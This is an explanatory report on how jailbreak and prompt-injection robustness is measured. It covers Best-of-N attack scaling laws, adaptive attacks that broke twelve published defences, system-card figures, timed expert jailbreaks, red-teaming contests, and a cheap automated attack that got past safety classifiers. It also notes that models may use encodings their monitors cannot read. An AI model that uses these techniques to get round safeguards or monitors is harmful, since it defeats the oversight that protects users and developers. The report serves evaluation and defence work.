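Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. When the requests were randomly altered and retried, the attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts each and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the success rate at 10,000 attempts was 89%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every plain request, but the attack still succeeded on about 50% of them. A run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

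Luck played a large part in these successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Repeating the unchanged request also worked occasionally, because models choose their words partly at random. But after 500 attempts with text prompts, randomly changing the request had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating it. When the model's randomness was set to zero, 500 repetitions hardly raised the success rate.

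The curves for most models had a similar shape, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the curve falls. The left side is zero when the attack has succeeded on every request. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope −b. Many models had similar slopes, but the starting levels varied widely.

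The two published points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet put b at roughly 0.28, since −log(ASR) falls from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000. At that slope, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). If the trend continued, success would reach about 88% at 100,000 attempts and 93% at a million, but nobody ran the attack that far.

Hughes and colleagues tested shorter forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and using it to predict success at the end of each run. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, which is good for such a simple method. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

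### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is surprising because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.001, that chance is 90% after 100 attempts, 37% after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000. A power law with a slope of 0.28 falls far more slowly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request followed its own exponential, while the average over requests followed a power law. They found the same when language models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems.

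This pattern arises because some requests are easier to attack than others. After k attempts, the easy requests have already succeeded, and most of those left have a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/k. Ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold. If the share of requests below the threshold shrinks by the same factor each time, the average follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with slope b appears exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1).

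The Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, makes it possible to work this out by hand. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), where α controls the shape near p = 0 and β the shape near p = 1. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1−p)^k:

1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1−p)^k × p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) dp ÷ B(α, β) = B(α, β+k) ÷ B(α, β)

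The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. Multiplying by (1−p)^k only raises β by k, so the integral is another constant of the same kind. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, this becomes

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α+β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+k) ÷ Γ(α+β+k)] ≈ [Γ(α+β) ÷ Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

The approximation works because the ratio Γ(β+k) ÷ Γ(α+β+k) approaches k^(−α) as k grows. When ASR@k is near 1, −log(ASR@k) almost equals 1 − ASR@k, so the approximation gives the curve Hughes and colleagues fitted, with b equal to α. Feng, Liu and colleagues give this derivation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) and use it to forecast success at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts. For the values of α and β they usually saw, the approximation is off by less than about 1%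 from 20 attempts onwards.

The slope therefore depends on how many requests have p near zero. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, and a smaller α puts more requests there. For example, two models can both fail on 10% of single attempts, with α = 1 and β = 9 for Model A, and α = 0.2 and β = 1.8 for Model B.

| Attempts per request | ASR@k, Model A | ASR@k, Model B |
|---|---|---|
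| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 34% |
| 100 | 92% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 83% |

A tester who tried each request once would have rated Models A and B equal, but their results diverge with repeated attempts. At large numbers of attempts, each further tenfold increase divides the share of requests that remain unbroken by about ten for Model A and by only about 1.6 for Model B. This is because Model A is slightly weak on almost every request, while Model B is very weak on a few and strong on most of the others.

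Attack success against Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the Best-of-N experiments, rose faster than any power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request could be broken within the limit on attempts, so no nearly unbreakable requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

Attacks can also differ in slope. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with the random changes from Best-of-N and with a language model trained to write jailbreaks. The trained attacker did better with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The fitted α and β are specific to one combination of attack, model, grader and list of requests, and replacing any of these can change the whole forecast.

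### Is it really a power law?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the curve isn't a clean power law. In experiments on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the values of p across requests fitted a log-normal distribution, in which log p follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. The slope therefore gradually increases with more attempts, and the hardest requests break sooner than a power law fitted to the early attempts would predict.

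This would be bad for defenders, and it may help explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for some models. The evidence is still thin, though. Most of Biroli's runs added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do to a closed model, although a check with character-level changes gave the same structure. The two kinds of curve also look much alike over the range tested so far, and with a few hundred requests, only a handful are left at the far end to tell them apart.

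Other researchers had reported that the power law becomes an exponential at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli suggests this happens because the test set is limited in size. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once attacks on the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's own exponential. In the three-request example, this happens after more than 10,000 attempts. A real attacker's list of possible requests is much longer, so the slow part of the curve may last longer than it does on a benchmark.

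### Repeated attempts in system cards

Prompt injection can succeed far more often over repeated attempts than a one-attempt score suggests. Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from human competitors' attacks that had worked on several models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Attack success against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as much as 92%.

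Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports much lower success rates. Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a rate of 0.1% at one attempt, and 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively after 100 attempts. By July, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models scored near the maximum, and it reported results on a newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark for Claude Opus 5. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each one-attempt score, assuming every scenario is equally hard and allowing for rounding in the smallest scores.

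| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | More attempts | If every scenario were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ART, indirect injection only | 0.1% | 9.6% at 100 | 5–14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, indirect injection only | 0.1% | 6.1% at 100 | 5–14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ART, indirect injection only | 0.1% | 4.8% at 100 | 5–14% |
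| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

The uneven difficulty of the scenarios is clear for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where far fewer scenarios broke than the last column predicts. Rounding hides any difference at one attempt between the three models tied at 0.1%. At 100 attempts, the weakest of the three looks twice as vulnerable as the strongest, but the test had only 19 scenarios, so the gap is a difference of about one scenario.

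The fall from 63% to 4.8% is not a clean measure of progress. The Anthropic card for Opus 4.5 reported both indirect injection alone and a combined score that added direct injection and jailbreaking, while the 2026 card covers only indirect injection. The comparison between companies on the newer benchmark is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested Claude models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards should favour the other companies, yet a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

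The newer benchmark also stops at 15 attempts. Anthropic says it has more realistic scenarios and gives more signal at low attempt counts, which helps in ranking models. But the old benchmark's most useful result for studying the effort gap was the attack success rate at 100 attempts. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust yet on the new benchmark, but a reader can infer little from that about how the model would fare against an attacker who tries hundreds of times.

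At least one developer, Anthropic, reports attack success for several attempt counts. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic's did this. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 and has since done the same for GPT-6 Astra.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Anthropic's cards also include tests with an automated attacker called Shade, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario, and give both the share of all attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken at least once. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes were all in one of 14.

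An attacker who needs one particular scenario to work would much prefer the coding pattern, because persistence succeeds in about a third of the cases. In the computer-use pattern, all 200 attempts fail in 13 of 14 cases. The developer would also prefer the computer-use pattern, because one repair might remove every known break.

Safeguards can lower the success rate per attempt without reducing the number of scenarios an attacker eventually breaks. Anthropic's additional safeguards for Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful coding attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Some scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which could easily be chance, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference. Safeguards had a larger effect in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer use with extended thinking, where they cut success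 at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, however, the attacker had broken 12 of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and 13 with them, so the test showed no benefit against an attacker with that many attempts.

Results can also vary widely with the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in coding across 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

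Anthropic says it deliberately designed these tests to favor the attacker. Shade trains on the test scenarios themselves, whereas real attackers don't usually know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair for an attacker who repeatedly targets one company, but they matter less for someone who plants the same injection on a public web page, where every agent that reads it is another attempt.

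### When the curve flattens

Some studies find that extra attempts soon stop helping. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tested an automated attack on four open-weight models with 50 HarmBench requests and up to 100 attempts at each. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 meant a nearly complete set of harmful instructions, and 5 meant a guide that even a novice could follow. (The paper writes "ASR@4" for a score of at least 4, which has nothing to do with four attempts.)

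| Model | Score of 4 or more after 10, 50 and 100 attempts | Score of 5 after 10, 50 and 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 62%, 88%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%, 100%, 100% | 36%, 68%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76%, 96%, 100% | 48%, 78%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40%, 74%, 90% | 28%, 46%, 72% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. This is true for the weaker models at the lower standard, because nothing was left to break. The figures for gpt-oss-120B support it less well. At the stricter standard, success rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100, so the curve was getting steeper when the test ended. Even at the lower standard, the unbroken share fell from 26% to 10% as attempts doubled from 50 to 100.

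With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so a second run might give somewhat different results. The attack also adapts to its earlier failures, so p probably rises during the search and the simple formula doesn't apply. Still, early saturation here seems to come from weak models and lenient standards. A developer who tested gpt-oss-120B with ten attempts and assumed the curve was about to flatten would have been badly wrong.

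The choice of axis also causes confusion. On an ordinary scale, any power law seems to level off because going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts adds little, but on a logarithmic scale the same curve keeps climbing. The logarithmic scale better describes an attacker who can automate the work and multiply attempts by 10 or 100.

A curve can also flatten because of measurement error. In the Best-of-N experiments, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large N because the automatic grader wrongly flagged some answers as harmful. The program then stopped working on those requests, and nobody resumed the attacks after human reviewers counted them as failures.

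A real plateau is also possible. If a filter blocks some requests every time, however they are randomly changed, then p is zero for those requests and more attempts of the same kind won't help. But a request with p = 0.00001 looks nearly the same in a test, since 10,000 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time.

### Scores that discount costly successes

Ordinary attack success rates give the same credit to a jailbreak that works at once and one that takes 200 calls. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that takes off something for persistence, on the grounds that every call gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Each request scores

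max(0, S − c × (K ÷ N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls to the model after the first, and N is the most that the attack may make. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so a success never scores below 0.8. One that uses half of the allowed calls scores 0.95. They average the scores over all requests and recommend reporting the result next to the ordinary rate.

In tests on three older open models, the discount lowered the ordinary success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points for GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimize a string of text. It lowered the rate by 3.4 to 12 points for PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another. It did not change the rate for a single-step attack, because K is zero.

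The PAIR results reveal a weakness in the method. PAIR used all 20 of its allowed rounds in these experiments, so every success received the full penalty. The ordinary rates of 17%, 31% and 60% each fell by exactly one fifth, to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, so the discounted score adds no information about PAIR. The penalty also depends on each attack's own limit, so a PAIR success after 20 rounds is penalized more than a GCG success halfway through GCG's limit of 250, although the PAIR attack used far fewer calls.

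A larger problem for studying the effort gap is that the discount lowers the score most when the attack needed persistence. That makes sense if repeated calls get attackers caught, but Menon and Cheng didn't test any detection system, and they chose the value of 0.2 rather than measuring it. Some calls also take more compute than others. Hughes and colleagues found that adding many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts, cut the attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Counting only calls would overstate the reduction in effort because it leaves out the extra text in each prompt.

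*Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median number of queries to the first success alongside the success rate. For a request with 4 successes in 100 stored attempts, taken in random order, the first success comes on average at about attempt 20 (101 ÷ 5). A query count is easier to interpret than a discounted percentage, but the median leaves out requests on which every attempt failed. A defence that stopped everything except one very easy request would therefore seem to fail almost immediately, so reports should also give the share of requests with no successes.

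## How much do skill, time and adaptation add?

Unlike an attacker who only makes random changes to a request, a skilled person learns from failed attempts, as does a program that reads the target's replies before writing the next one. Evidence on how much this adds comes from government experts who timed themselves, researchers who set out to break published defences, and contests with hundreds or thousands of entrants.

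### How long experts take

UK AISI's red team times its own searches for universal jailbreaks. In tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, the team took ten minutes to find a jailbreak for one leading model and over seven hours for another released six months later. The two jailbreaks performed similarly. UK AISI links the longer search time to safeguards that several companies had added by then, including new safety training, more live monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

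Other comparisons show large differences without a six-month wait. Some come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading models six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer: two recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of request: one model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

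The talk's published summary describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Changing only the type of request on a single model changed the time thirtyfold, nearly as much as the six months did, so any chart of progress depends heavily on which models and requests it includes. Even within one type of misuse, UK AISI found that a model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

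Up to that report, which covers models released through October 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, says the institute's universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, some of which took only hours, kept working through long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release.

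The seven hours in one year were for biology and the six in the next were for hacking, on different models, and the testers had changed too, so the similar times don't show that defenses stood still. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If both sides improve at the same rate, the time needed to break a model stays flat, but an attacker still using last year's methods may find the newer model much harder to break.

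### What the hours leave out

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because so few people are timed. UK AISI gives the time an expert needed for each model, without a range, and experts may differ a lot. Suppose that one expert's time is typically within a factor of three of the average expert's, in either direction. A measured ratio of 40 between two models, with one search each, would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 8 to about 190, within just one standard error each way. The second model was almost certainly harder to break, but it is much less certain that it was 40 times harder.

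The seven hours also exclude the team's earlier work. When Davies gave his talk, his team had been attacking models for two years and spent much of its time looking for new methods. Someone starting with nothing would have to repeat much of that work or find it in public sources. The hours don't count the work done by machines either. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied. An hour spent supervising such a program can include more attempts than weeks of typing.

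Times also depend on what counts as success, so the following three can't be converted into one another. UK AISI's seven hours were for answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's, while the 27-hour average from the bounty on Anthropic's first-generation classifiers was for answers with half the detail. The newspaper's six hours were for "hacking tips", with no standard stated.

The 27-hour average is also misleading because it covers only the people who succeeded. It leaves out anyone who gave up after 50 hours, even though such a failure is some of the best evidence that the task was hard. When a whole team fails, as the four private teams did with GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's criteria, its time to success should be recorded as longer than the time it worked. Statisticians have methods for analyzing unfinished searches like these, but they need the number of hours worked in the failed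 attempts.

Time-to-jailbreak doesn't account for reuse, which is perhaps its most important omission. Only the first person to find a method needs the seven hours. If the method became public, the next attacker would need only minutes, as in the ten-minute result, until the developer fixed the flaw. Time-to-jailbreak therefore estimates the effort of discovering a method, while the effort later attackers need depends on how fast methods spread and how fast developers patch them, which a timed test can't measure.

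### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adaptation more directly in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

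The automated attacks all run the same loop. A program proposes some attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising attacks and uses them to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after reading their results, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also changes the attacking model's weights, so it gets better at attacking that particular defence. The team tried a gradient-based attack on only one defence and considers such attacks unreliable against language models.

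Seven of the 12 defences are add-ons that the team could test on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The table shows the share of scenarios broken by the benchmark's fixed attack and by the search attack, for two of the four underlying models. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

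| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
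| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, which also relies on training, and on 98% against RPO, which adds optimized protective text to the prompt. It succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another training method. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspect text. It missed almost no attacks in its original tests, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed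 it every time.

The Data Sentinel run also shows that a tester who runs out of budget too early can report a weak defence as strong. At first the target immediately refused the attacker's simple prompts, and the scores stayed low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly and ended with an attack that exploited details of the mechanism.

The comparison between the two kinds of attack mixes adaptation with persistence, because the fixed attack is a single template while the search gets up to 800 tries. Separating the two effects would take a third attacker with 800 tries and no feedback. The searches usually succeeded long before the limit, though. Where they succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

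The results for MELON show more cleanly how much knowledge of the defence helps. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with access to the paper and the implementation.

Some of the attackers' advantages were unrealistic. The search attack on the filters had access to the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker started from a private model with no safety training. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not the resources needed to break it. They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper is therefore strong evidence about how these 12 defences had been tested, but weaker evidence about whether good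 defences are possible.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which slightly underrates one or two of the 12 defences. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop could be luck, because they ran the search once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

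### Why a low score against a fixed list says little

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack scored 0% in all eight setups, including the one with no defence. The adaptive search scored between 47% and 81% in the same setups. Running only the fixed attack would not have distinguished a defended model from an undefended one.

If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the two kinds of test measure different quantities:

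Score on a fixed list = average of s(a) over the attacks on the list

Exposure to an adaptive attacker = largest s(a) among all the attacks that person can find

A developer can bring the success rate of a fixed list of attacks down to zero by blocking everything on the list, without lowering the success rate of an attacker who searches for new ones. That attacker's success rate also grows with effort, because a larger budget lets them search through more attacks, while the fixed list's rate stays the same. Defence designers often train on published attacks, which makes the problem worse. Training against a fixed set of attacks failed for the same reason in image recognition, where this argument is about a decade older. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help.

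A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date as new models are released. For GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts written by attacking programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, so, as it notes, those models' lower scores are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which guards against a model that has only learned one attacker's style, but none of the prompts were written against Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those attacks were aimed at older models too, some of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Astra also improved on OpenAI's adaptive tests, which is better evidence that it is harder to jailbreak.

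Fixed lists are still useful because they take little effort to run, they show whether an old jailbreak has started working again, and a high attack success rate on one is a real cause for concern.

### The best individual and the crowd

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges on AgentDojo tasks. Participants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent work and see whether it had fallen for the attack, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place.

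The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

The crowd's advantage over the program came more from the variety of its attackers than from any one brilliant attacker. Suppose that only one participant in a hundred can break a particular scenario. A red team of ten people picked at random has about a 10% chance of including one, while a crowd of 300 has about a 95% chance. A real red team picks its members for skill, which improves its odds, but ten specialists with similar training may all miss the same thing. The program was also at a disadvantage because it got only one run at each scenario, while as many as several hundred people attempted it.

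Success rates per submission in the contest look very different. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is a big reduction for a lone attacker, but one success still takes only about 250 submissions on average, and a crowd soon sends that many. Some of the other rates are poor measures of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. It seems more likely that different people tried the two versions, or that they had practised more on one, than that Spotlighting helps attackers. The paper warns that beginners and people who repeatedly send the same thing can distort an average.

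### Nearly two thousand people against 22 models

Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with UK AISI's support from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 leading models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, for example as a clerk with access to medical records, and participants had to make them break a stated rule. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Participants repeatedly got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour it was tested on.

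Zou and colleagues also count by user session, and the average success rate is then 12.7%. Attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action, with success rates of 4.2% for typed attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones.

Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best. OpenAI's o3 entered late, which may have inflated attackers' success rate against it, presumably because participants had had weeks of practice by then. If so, a model's rank in a single contest depends partly on when it joined.

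On average, each participant made about 900 attempts and had about 31 successes. Zou and colleagues give no breakdown by participant, so these averages could reflect 2,000 people of similar ability, or a few dozen specialists and many people who broke almost nothing. The prizes rewarded the number of breaks, speed and being first, which would favour a small group of committed people. The breakdown would be more useful than the total to a developer deciding whether to hire ten experts or invite thousands of people.

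The contest does show that reusing attacks is cheap. Organizers paid $171,800 in prizes for the original attacks. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of them and spent around $1,000 on transfer experiments, which replayed attacks on other models. The selected attacks broke 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, depending on the model, and close to 100% after ten attempts for most models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. One template, with only the harmful task swapped, broke 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

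A year later, the results looked broadly similar. Gray Swan reported in March 2026 that 464 red teamers had used hidden instructions to attack 13 leading models more than 272,000 times, and that no model "came out clean". OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks chosen from the 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was clearly better at resisting attacks people had already found, but the contests took place months before its release, so participants probably never had a chance to adapt to it.

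### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack in the 2025 contest. UK AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of the contest's attacks against it. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

A model's capability is only weakly linked to its robustness. Zou and colleagues point out that o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Newer models weren't reliably more robust than older ones either. More time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

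With only about 20 models, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, and the true correlation could also be moderately strong. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier. GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, as Davies concedes, and the attacks came from a contest in which many of the same models were targets. Still, the data rule out fairly well that capability alone explains differences like the fortyfold one in attack time. Davies attributes those differences to developers' targeted investment in separate classifiers and robustness training.

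UK AISI adds that greater model capability can even help the attacker when the safeguards don't keep up. If a model understands a language or encoding that its weaker monitor can't read, the attacker and the model can converse in it without the monitor noticing.

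## What changes when attackers automate?

During Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, people opened about 80 chats per hour of work. A program can send requests for as long as the service accepts them, and its owner can run several copies at once. Hours measure effort fairly well when people type the requests, but when a program sends them, most of the effort goes into queries and computing power, and an hour of an expert's time can produce anywhere from 80 to 80,000 attempts.

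### A $330 attack

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes a program that repeatedly changes the text placed before a harmful question until a classifier accepts the question. The program's only feedback is which attempts the classifier blocks. The institute tested it against two of the best-defended systems then in use. Scores in the table are the share of required technical details that appeared in the answers.

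| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of running the attack | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting | 75.6% |
| Score for the best of 50 tries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra prompting | 94.3% |

Both jailbreaks were universal, in that they worked on biological misuse questions the program hadn't used to develop them. Anthropic confirmed that the one against its system would have met its bug bounty standard.

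UK AISI contrasts the automated attack with the 3,700 hours of human work that had produced only one fully successful jailbreak. The contrast mostly disappears when effort is counted in queries. Bounty hunters sent 695,000 queries to the first-generation classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and found four jailbreaks that answered every question. The comparison is rough because the grading differed, but the program doesn't seem to have been more effective per query than the people. Its queries were much cheaper, at about a twentieth of a cent each, and people would have needed some 8,000 hours to open 660,000 chats at the demonstration's pace.

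The $330 leaves out most of the human work, though. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The team also used a simple jailbreak that people had found to get past the model's own refusals. But the development has to happen only once. If it takes D expert hours, and each new system takes another s hours to set up and supervise, then the average over n systems is

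expert hours per system = D ÷ n + s

If development takes D = 1,000 hours and attacking each system takes another s = 10 hours, the first system takes 1,010 hours, and the average over 50 systems is 30 hours each. A tester could truthfully report that the attack on the fiftieth system took 10 hours or more than 1,000, depending on whether they count development time.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the attack got 92–100% of jailbroken biology queries past the latest deployed classifier on three later Claude models and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. The 92–100% figure is for a classifier that judges one exchange at a time. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, which would have a better chance of noticing several hundred thousand requests.

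### People and programs on the same puzzles

Few attackers have a research team, so results from ordinary users are also relevant. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Players solve its puzzles by making a language model reveal a secret or break some other rule. They solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation, which was about 5% of cases. The success rate was 76.9% with automation alone and 63.1% with a mixture of automated and manual sessions.

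Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded, so much of automation's advantage probably came from making more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472 attempts in an automated session and 8 in a manual one. The automated figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because 868 sessions of that length would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the remaining attempts average about 70 per automated session. With either figure, automated players made many times more attempts but had only about one and a half times the success rate, which fits the slow growth that other researchers have found with repeated sampling.

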